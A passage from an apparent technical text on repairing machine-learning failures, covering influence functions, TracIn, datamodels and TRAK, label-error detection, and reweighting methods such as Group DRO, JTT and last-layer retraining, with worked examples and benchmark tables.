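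Sometimes a developer can state the general idea directly as a rule. Wang and colleagues' rule about passing stopped every version of the first trick at once, and they confirmed that the later adversary never won with that trick. But such a rule needs an exact description of the mistake, and nobody had an equally simple rule for when a ring of stones is in danger.

When no such rule exists, the developer can check how far a repair generalises by leaving one kind of failure out of retraining and then testing on it. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, training on handwritten and paraphrased failures made the classifier harder to attack with the word-replacement tool before it had trained on any examples made with that tool, so at least part of the repair carried over to a new method of attack.

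A stricter test is to search again after retraining, preferably with different people or a newly trained attacker. Dreossi and colleagues searched again, but with the same renderer. Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defence would have looked nearly complete if they had tested it only on the earlier adversaries.

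## Tracing failures to training points and removing them

Adding examples helps when the training data lack something, but a failure can also come from points already there, such as mislabeled photographs. A developer who finds those points can correct or remove them. The direct way to find them is to leave out one point, retrain, and see whether the failure goes away. Doing this for each of 50,000 training images would take 50,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect of leaving out each point instead.

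### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method that statisticians had used since the 1970s. Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss L. Now give one training point z a little extra weight ε:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \;\bigl[L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\text{loss}_z(\theta)\bigr]$$

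The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \text{loss}_z(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

For a small ε, the new parameters are close to θ̂, where the gradient of L is zero. The first term is therefore about H(θ_ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Dropping terms of order ε² gives

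$$\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla \text{loss}_z(\hat\theta)$$

Removing z from a set of n points means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the estimate:

$$\text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \text{loss}_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \text{loss}_z$$

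A negative value means that removing z should lower the test loss, so z was harmful.

A simple example is a model with a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(x − θ)² on each point. The best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted shift has the right direction but is only three-quarters of the true size, because the formula uses the curvature of all four points when only three remain. With 10,000 points, this error would be 0.01% of the true shift.

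The test loss adds a second approximation. On a test value of 2, the loss and its gradient are both 2, so the formula predicts a change of ¼ × 2 × (−6) = −3. That would make the loss −1, but a squared loss can't be negative, and the actual loss falls to 0. The formula still ranks all four training points correctly, from the one whose removal helps most to the one whose removal hurts most.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training points counteract a change. Koh and Liang show why it matters with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so leaving out the inverse Hessian makes every training 7 appear to help the classifier recognise a test 7, when many are harmful.

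A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store and invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating, for each test input, the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient, which takes only repeated gradient-like calculations. They then multiply the result by each training point's gradient.

To test whether the method could explain a failure, the researchers trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to predict who would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model trained on the remaining data made errors on many children in the test set. For one such error, the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned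 pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed it away. The model's coefficients would not have revealed this, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

Koh and Liang also used influence to cause failures. They took a network that told dogs from fish, retrained only its last layer, and looked for an invisible change to one of its 1,800 training images that would make the network mislabel a chosen test image. They succeeded for 57% of the 591 test images it had labelled correctly. Ambiguous or mislabelled training images worked well because the network had a high loss on them and they already influenced it strongly.

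### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a linear classifier trained on MNIST. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.86. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2021) reported much worse results and found that the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the regularisation and even the choice of test input.

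The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is usually true of a deep network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Three come from the difference between retraining and what the formula describes:

- Retraining from scratch may end at a quite different solution, while the formula describes a small move away from the current one.
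- The Hessian often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal, which has the same effect as penalising any movement of the parameters.
- Training usually stops early, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing point.

The other two are calculation errors, which come from treating curves as straight lines and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. For most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller.

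Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to another question. Write θ_s for the parameters at the end of training and D_i for a measure of how far the prediction on training point i moves away from its current value. The estimate approximates the solution of

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\text{loss}_z(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2$$

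This solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It raises the loss on one training point, z, while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to where they were, which in effect makes the network forget z. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured change in test loss for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current parameters | PBRF |
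|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 removed points, so anything between about −0.44 and 0.44 could be due to chance. The points were also chosen at random, and most single points have so little effect that small differences between training runs can hide it. Koh and Liang had tested the 100 most influential points and retrained from the current parameters, both of which make agreement more likely. The evidence for the PBRF is strong but not uniform, since the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. A few points with large effects may therefore account for much of the 0.93.

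Bae and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled points. But a developer who deletes a point and retrains from scratch gets the result in the first column, which the estimates hardly predict. The estimates are therefore better for choosing which points to consider removing than for predicting the effect of removing them.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found that two training runs that differ by a tiny change in the loss can drift increasingly far apart, so influence estimates become less accurate the longer the network trains after the change. They suggest using the estimates only over short stretches of training. In their experiments, a few extra training steps on the influential examples were enough to correct wrong predictions. *MAGIC* (Ilyas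 and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then differentiates through the whole training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. Whenever training uses a point z, it moves the parameters by −η times the gradient of the loss on z, where η is the step size. This lowers the test loss by about η times the product of the two gradients. Their method, TracIn, adds up these reductions. Storing the parameters at every step would take too much space, so in practice it uses checkpoints θ_1, ..., θ_K, copies of the parameters that developers save during training anyway:

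$$\text{TracIn}(z, \text{test}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla \text{loss}_z(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla \text{loss}_{\text{test}}(\theta_k)$$

A positive score means that z helped.

The choice of checkpoints can change whether a training point looks helpful or harmful. Suppose that, in the example with four numbers, the test value is 2, the step size is 0.1 and training starts at θ = 0. At the start, the point 10 pulls θ up towards 2, and the product of the gradients is (−10) × (−2) = 20. At θ = 4, it pulls θ away from 2, and the product is (−6) × 2 = −12. With one checkpoint at θ = 0 and one at θ = 4, the score is 0.1 × (20 − 12) = 0.8, so the point looks helpful, although removing it would lower the test loss from 2 to 0. Adding a second checkpoint at θ = 4 changes the score to −0.4, which makes the point look harmful.

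Schioppa and colleagues make a related criticism, that the sum treats the training steps as independent. Skipping z at one step would change the parameters that every later step starts from. The paper derives the term the sum omits, which involves the Hessian at each step.

Garima and colleagues argue that measuring a training point's influence by leaving it out fails when the data contain copies of it. If a wrongly labelled photograph appears five times, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, even though the five together may cause the error. TracIn assigns influence to each copy.

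### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel predicts a network's output directly from the list of points in its training set. To fit one, researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's output on the test input. The output is usually the log-odds of the correct label. They then look for coefficients τ_i such that, for a training subset D,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i$$

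Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 50%, so the log-odds are 0. If one training photograph has a coefficient of −0.9, leaving it out should raise the log-odds to 0.9, a probability of 71%. The coefficients are additive, so we can also sum them to predict the effect of removing a thousand points, which a formula for removing one point was not designed to do.

Training enough networks to fit the coefficients directly is expensive. TRAK, a faster method by Park and colleagues, calculates them from gradients. For each example it takes the gradient of the log-odds and uses a random projection to compress it into a short vector g. The score is

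$$\tau_i = g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_j g_j g_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1} g_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

where p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct label of training point i. (In the version that Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, print, the last factor refers to the test input. This looks like a slip, because it would rescale all of that input's scores equally.) The formula resembles an influence function with a much smaller matrix in place of the Hessian.

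TRAK also averages its scores over several networks, which reduces the effect of chance in any one run. Jain and colleagues used 100 networks, each trained on half of the data, so the scores took roughly as much compute as 50 ordinary training runs.

### Finding wrong labels

Researchers often test influence methods by planting wrong labels in the training data and measuring how many a method finds. They rank training points by self-influence, the effect of a point on its own loss. Mislabeled points tend to rank high because little else in the training data supports their labels. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the network reproduces that label only because it trained on that photograph. It would probably label a typical cat photograph correctly without having trained on it, because other cat photographs support the label "cat".

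Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 training emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects the flipped ones. Checking in this order restored test accuracy with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss, and with far fewer than checking at random.

Garima and colleagues tested more realistic errors by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the incorrect label that a trained network scored highest for each. Training on these labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and another method placed fewer than half of them there. A reviewer who checked the first 10,000 of the 50,000 images in TracIn's ranking would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with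 about 1,000 in a random sample of the same size.

TracIn probably did better than influence functions partly because it used checkpoints. By the end of training, the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so its final parameters hold less information about which labels were hard to learn. An early checkpoint ranked many mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more trucks there. The comparison was somewhat unequal because the influence functions used only the final network. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

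In both experiments the researchers could correct the labels and keep the images. A developer who instead deleted everything near the top of the list would lose about 6,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images along with the 4,000 mislabelled ones.

### Removing points that hurt the worst group

Jain and colleagues use TRAK to raise worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of inputs where the network does worst. In one task, the network classifies faces as young or old after training on photographs in which most old people are men and most young people are women. It learns to use sex as a clue to age, and often misclassifies old women and young men.

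Their method, D3M, needs group labels only for a small validation set. For each training point i, it averages the TRAK scores over the validation inputs in each group g to get τ_i(g). It then combines the groups, giving more weight to those with a higher loss ℓ_g:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Finally, the method removes every training point with a negative A_i and retrains. If a hard group has a loss of 1.5 and an easy group has a loss of 0.2, their weights are 79% and 21%. A photograph that raises the log-odds by 0.3 in the easy group and lowers them by 0.1 in the hard group has A_i = 0.21 × 0.3 − 0.79 × 0.1 = −0.016, so the method removes it even though it helps the easy group more than it hurts the hard one.

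The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four tasks. Balancing means randomly removing examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which requires group labels for the whole training set.

| Task | Ordinary training | Balancing | D3M | D3M without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age (young or old) | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CelebA-Blond (hair colour) | 45.9 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
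| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.2 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

D3M did better than balancing on every task and kept more of the data. On CelebA-Age, balancing removes 30,000 of 50,000 photographs, while D3M needed to remove about 10,000. Elsewhere, Jain and colleagues say D3M removes 2.4 times fewer than balancing, which would mean 12,500. The figures may differ because removing every photograph with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number.

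Many of the photographs with the most negative scores had labelling errors. Others belonged to recognisable types, such as young people with grey hair or old people with bushy eyebrows. Removing all photographs of five such types raised worst-group accuracy to only 68.4%, compared with 75.6% for removing individual photographs. A readable description of the harmful points can be a poor rule for removing them, because deleting every photograph of a young person with grey hair leaves the network no examples of such people to learn from.

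The version without group labels guesses the groups from the TRAK scores of the validation inputs. It puts these scores in a table and finds the direction in which they differ most. This assumes that predictions for a hidden group depend on different training points from predictions for the rest. The results are impressive given how little information the method uses. But for MultiNLI, the researchers inspected several directions and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation, so a person had to recognise the hidden group. On ImageNet, the method separated photographs of tench, a kind of fish, with people from those without, and improved worst-group accuracy. However, each ImageNet class has only 50 test photographs, and accuracy measured on a group of 25 has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

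### Language-model training data

Retraining a large language model many times takes too much compute, so attribution for these models relies mainly on gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the approximation that Bae and colleagues analysed and adopts their interpretation of it. Its estimates therefore apply to a model that stays close to the existing one, rather than one retrained without the text in question.

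Researchers often use such scores to choose which training data to keep. In 2024, Engstrom and colleagues used datamodels to select pretraining text, and Xia and colleagues selected examples for fine-tuning. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) instead traces harmful replies back to the training examples that most influenced them, so that a developer can remove those examples. This approach needs examples of the bad behaviour but, unlike a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, doesn't need a list of harmful categories in advance.

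*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the scores without removing training points or retraining the model. In activation steering, a developer changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector, usually calculated from example texts, to its internal activations. The paper uses influence to decide how much each text counts in that calculation. It argues that the correction for curvature favours texts relevant to the chosen concept over texts that would disturb the model more broadly.

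Copies are likely to be a bigger problem for text than for photographs, because many documents repeat the same claim in different words. Deleting only the most influential document may not change the model's behaviour, so a filter has to find every document that makes the claim.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

Some researchers remove points because they are hard for the network to learn, without tracing any particular failure to them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this in adversarial training. (This is a different Lee from the one who worked on adaptive stress testing.) They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network got it wrong during training.

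Removing the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

Lee and colleagues' explanation uses the distinction between robust and fragile features described earlier. They assume that a hard image shares no robust features with the rest of its class, so the network can resist attacks on it only by memorising details peculiar to that image, which don't help with new images. In one test, networks that had trained on the 5,000 hardest images got up to 100% of them right under attack, while networks that had not trained on them got 0%. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the researchers chose images that a network kept getting wrong even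 while training on them, so a network that never saw them was unlikely to do well.

A better test was to train networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. With ordinary training, such a network reached 77.60% accuracy, almost as high as the 78.46% of a network trained on the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the network trained on hard images had a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the one trained on easy images reached 39.56%. The hard images therefore contain patterns that hold for new images, but an attacker can reverse most of them.

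Using this finding requires choosing a difficulty threshold for removing images. Removing more hard images improved robust accuracy until about 20% were gone and reduced it after that. The best amount to remove also depended on how large a change the attacker could make. With a limit of 2/255, removing even 10% slightly lowered robust accuracy. Difficulty is continuous, with no natural cutoff, and testing each threshold takes another run of adversarial training.

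Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images and soften the labels of the hard ones. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1. Label smoothing sets a lower target, such as 0.9, and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other labels. In their method, called difficulty proportional label smoothing, the target for image i is

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1 - \lambda)\, s_i$$

where s_i is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is the target for the hardest image. If λ is 0.7, an image of medium difficulty has a target of 0.85 and the easiest keeps a target of 1. The network then has less reason to memorise the hard images but can still learn from them.

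The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. A³ is a stronger attack than the PGD test.

| Training | Unchanged images | Under PGD | Under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, ordinary labels | 87.19 | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| Without the hardest 10% | 86.44 | 56.18 | 52.56 |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 86.96 | 57.20 | 51.99 |
| More smoothing for harder images | 87.13 | 58.43 | 54.03 |

Equal smoothing applied the same average amount of smoothing, so the gain comes from concentrating it on the hard images. Lee and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across four datasets, two training methods and three limits. Under A³, their method had the highest robust accuracy in all 12, while removal beat ordinary adversarial training in 9.

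The PGD figures can exaggerate the benefit. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the new method raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under A³ rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%. The softer labels may have caused gradient masking on SVHN.

### Rare points that look like mistakes

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, give the main evidence against removing points because they are hard. They define how strongly a network memorises a training point as

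$$P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) \;-\; P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

and estimate it by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. If networks label a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.75. A typical photograph has a score near 0. When Feldman and Zhang removed highly memorised points and trained again, accuracy fell by more than it did after removing equally many random points. The losses included rare test inputs that closely resembled one of the removed points.

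The accuracy lost by removing rare examples can add up when a dataset contains many rare kinds of input. Suppose 2,000 kinds each appear once among 50,000 training images and are equally rare in use. Together they make up 4% of new inputs. If memorising the single example of each kind lets the network get half of those inputs right, and it would otherwise get none right, removing the examples lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points.

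Removing hard images also lowered accuracy on unchanged images in Lee and colleagues' experiments, although they advise limiting the influence of hard examples. The improvement they found was in robust accuracy, so their experiments give little reason to remove hard images when training a network that nobody will attack with pixel changes.

A wrongly labelled photograph of a cat and the only correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed can get the same score. Networks that weren't trained on one of these images will usually predict a different label for it, so memorisation, self-influence and training difficulty are all high for both. A person can usually tell them apart by looking. Correcting a wrong label is better than deleting the image, but if the label is right, the developer still has to decide whether to keep, reduce or increase the image's weight.

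## Reweighting training points

Suppose a training set has 950 points from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. In ordinary training every point has a weight of 1, so the minority group has 5% of the total weight. Giving each minority point a weight of 19 raises the group's total to 19 × 50 = 950, matching the majority's. Removing 900 majority points at random also balances the groups, but leaves only 100 points to learn from.

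Both methods require the developer to know which points belong to the minority. An expert or a slice discovery program can sometimes identify these points. Otherwise, the developer needs a rule that finds them and sets their weights automatically.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

A weight of 19 gives the two groups equal totals, but one group may still be harder to learn and end up with a higher loss. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

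$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train networks this way by giving each group a share of the total weight and repeating two steps. In outline, they first multiply each group's share by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small step size, and rescale the shares to sum to 1. Then they adjust θ to lower the loss weighted by those shares. If two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, ten rounds with η = 0.1 raise the harder group's share to 73%, provided the losses stay the same. The share keeps growing until the other group has the higher loss. All this adds less than 5% to the training time.

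Sometimes no fixed group weights can give the same result as group DRO. For example, suppose a network has three possible settings, which give two groups losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.6. Group DRO picks the third, since its worst loss is 0.6 and the others' is 1. Minimizing a weighted average never picks the third, because whatever the weights, one of the other two settings has an average of 0.5 or less.

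Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with fixed weights that give every group equal total weight. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with Group DRO. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, fixed weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while Group DRO raised it to 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

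### When the network fits every point

If a network can bring the loss on every training point to zero, it doesn't have to trade off one point against another, whatever their weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

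A linear classifier shows why. Let the nearest minority point lie at −1 and the nearest majority point at +1, and let the classifier's score be s(x − b), so that b is the boundary and s is the size of the parameter. The cross-entropy loss on a well-classified point shrinks roughly exponentially with its distance from the boundary. With a weight w on the minority point, the total is about

$$w\,e^{-s(1+b)} + e^{-s(1-b)}$$

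which is lowest at b = ln(w)/(2s). For w = 19, the boundary is at 0.29 when s is 5, but at 0.03 when s is 50. Training keeps increasing s, because a larger s lowers both losses, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint whatever the weight. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this fading effect.

The formula also suggests keeping s small as a remedy. An L2 penalty does this by adding a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, and early stopping ends training before s has grown. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters. As expected, Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect and dropout did not. They object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty, so a developer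 can't simply calculate the right weight. In practice, developers stop training many networks early enough anyway. They usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, while the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO has the same requirement. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the smallest group is blond men.

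| Task | How training was limited | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual settings, full fit | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual settings, full fit | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation (the general name for such limits) made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups. A network that can't fit every training point will get some wrong, and ordinary training concentrates these errors in the group that contributes least to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, but it can help only when the network can't fit every point. The penalty also had to be very strong, at 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds.

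Small groups are also easier to overfit. With the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, so that training gives more weight to small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

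*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports that removing majority points can work where weighting fails, in networks large enough to fit all their training data. The linear example suggests why: removal can take away the points nearest the boundary, whereas weighting leaves every point in place.

### Upweighting the first model's errors

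Group DRO needs a group label for every training point, which is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced JTT, a method that instead uses a network's mistakes to choose which points to upweight. The developer trains a first network briefly and collects the training points it gets wrong. A second network then trains on all the data, with each of those points repeated a fixed number of times. The first network has to stop training early, because a network that fits all the training data makes no errors on it to collect.

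On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 images (87.5%) of water birds on land, the smallest group, but these made up only 19.1% of its errors. More than half of the errors were water birds on water, which have the expected background but a fairly rare label. Without these images, the second network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

When Liu and colleagues replaced each image that the first network got wrong with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed (86.0%). So JTT works by finding the right groups, and the misclassified images are no more useful than others from those groups.

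JTT still needs group labels on a small validation set, which the developer uses to choose the number of repeats and when to stop. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, below the 72.6% of ordinary training. It was 86.9% when they used group labels on 119 validation images, and 76.0% when they used half as many.

### Learning the weights from clean data

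Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, let a small, carefully labelled validation set determine the weights. At each training step, they compare the gradient of the loss on each training point in the batch with the gradient of the validation loss:

$$w_i \;\propto\; \max\bigl(0,\; \nabla \text{loss}_i(\theta) \cdot \nabla \text{loss}_{\text{val}}(\theta)\bigr)$$

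This is the same product that TracIn adds up over a training run. If three points have products of 4, 1 and −3, their weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A point gets no weight at a step where learning from it would raise the validation loss. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

The method can handle both rare classes and wrong labels because it doesn't assume that a high loss indicates one or the other. When 9s outnumbered 4s 200 to 1, it kept the increase in error to about 2% with only ten validation images, and the other methods tested did far worse.

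The results on wrong labels are less convincing. Ren and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy and learned weights reached 86.9%, but weights drawn at random at every step reached 86.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from an effect that random weights share, probably regularisation. In a harder test, which changed 40% of the labels to one particular class, random weights reached only 69.5%, compared with 86.7% for learned weights. But stopping training early and then training briefly on the same 100 clean images gave 85.2%. On CIFAR-100 the learned weights had a clearer lead over this simple alternative, with 59.3% against 55.2%.

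### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a score for each label by multiplying the features from the earlier layers by learned parameters and adding the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then keep the earlier layers fixed and replace the last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which every group is the same size.

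This can work only if the earlier layers have learned the right features. To check, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified 38.4% of its worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but 94% on the grey ones. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions on ordinary images.

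The new layer needs data that the network hasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the original training data gave significantly worse results. This may be because the network has memorised its few training examples of a rare group, and memorised features look more useful on those images than they are on new ones. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) therefore divides the training data, using one part to train the features and the other to train the last layer.

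A new last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that this loss does occur, and that choosing features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in another experiment, where they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with scrambled textures to make it rely more on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the retrained classifier classified by shape 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4%. A network trained from scratch on those pictures did so 81.4% of the time.

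### Scores on the shared benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracies (%) that Kirichenko and colleagues measured or collected from earlier work. CivilComments is a set of online comments, some of them toxic, grouped by the religion, gender or other identity they mention.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair) | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
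| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Equal-sized groups, by removal | All data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | All data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last layer only | Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Retraining the last layer offers the best tradeoff here, since it roughly matches Group DRO with far fewer group labels and much less computation. But it reduces accuracy somewhat on common inputs. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

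Differences of a few points mean little, because ordinary training on Waterbirds scored 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison of methods, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues', and 74.9% in the table above. Results on CivilComments give little evidence about group methods in particular, because Liu and colleagues found that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments worked about as well as Group DRO.

Later comparisons reached more cautious conclusions. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* (2023) and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift, such as misleading correlations, but not with others. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers rarely compare similar methods, and that it remains unclear how to remove shortcuts when fine-tuning a large pretrained network.

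### Weights in adversarial training

Some versions of adversarial training also give more weight to hard images. MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds on the TRADES loss described earlier. It multiplies the term for changes in the predicted probabilities by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label on the unchanged image:

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x', y) + \beta\,\bigl(1 - p_y(x)\bigr)\,\text{KL}\bigl(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\bigr)$$

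Here x′ is the attacked image, and the first term is a modified cross-entropy loss. If the network assigns a 20% probability to an image's correct label, the image gets a factor of 0.8, and at 95% it gets 0.05. Singh and colleagues say the extra penalty applies only to images the network already misclassifies, but the formula gives every image some weight.

Geometry-aware weighting, or GAIRAT, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the number of PGD steps κ needed to make the network err. If an image needs few steps, it probably lies close to the decision boundary and gets a large weight. With at most K steps, the weight before rescaling is

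$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 + \tanh\bigl(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

If λ is 0 and K is 10, an image that needs three steps gets a weight of 0.98, while one that needs seven gets 0.02. The network therefore learns almost nothing from images that already resist the attack fairly well.

The resulting robustness was smaller than it first appeared. Hitaj and colleagues (2021) tested a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 55% to 44% when they multiplied its logits by a constant before running the attack. A drop like this is a sign of the gradient masking described earlier.

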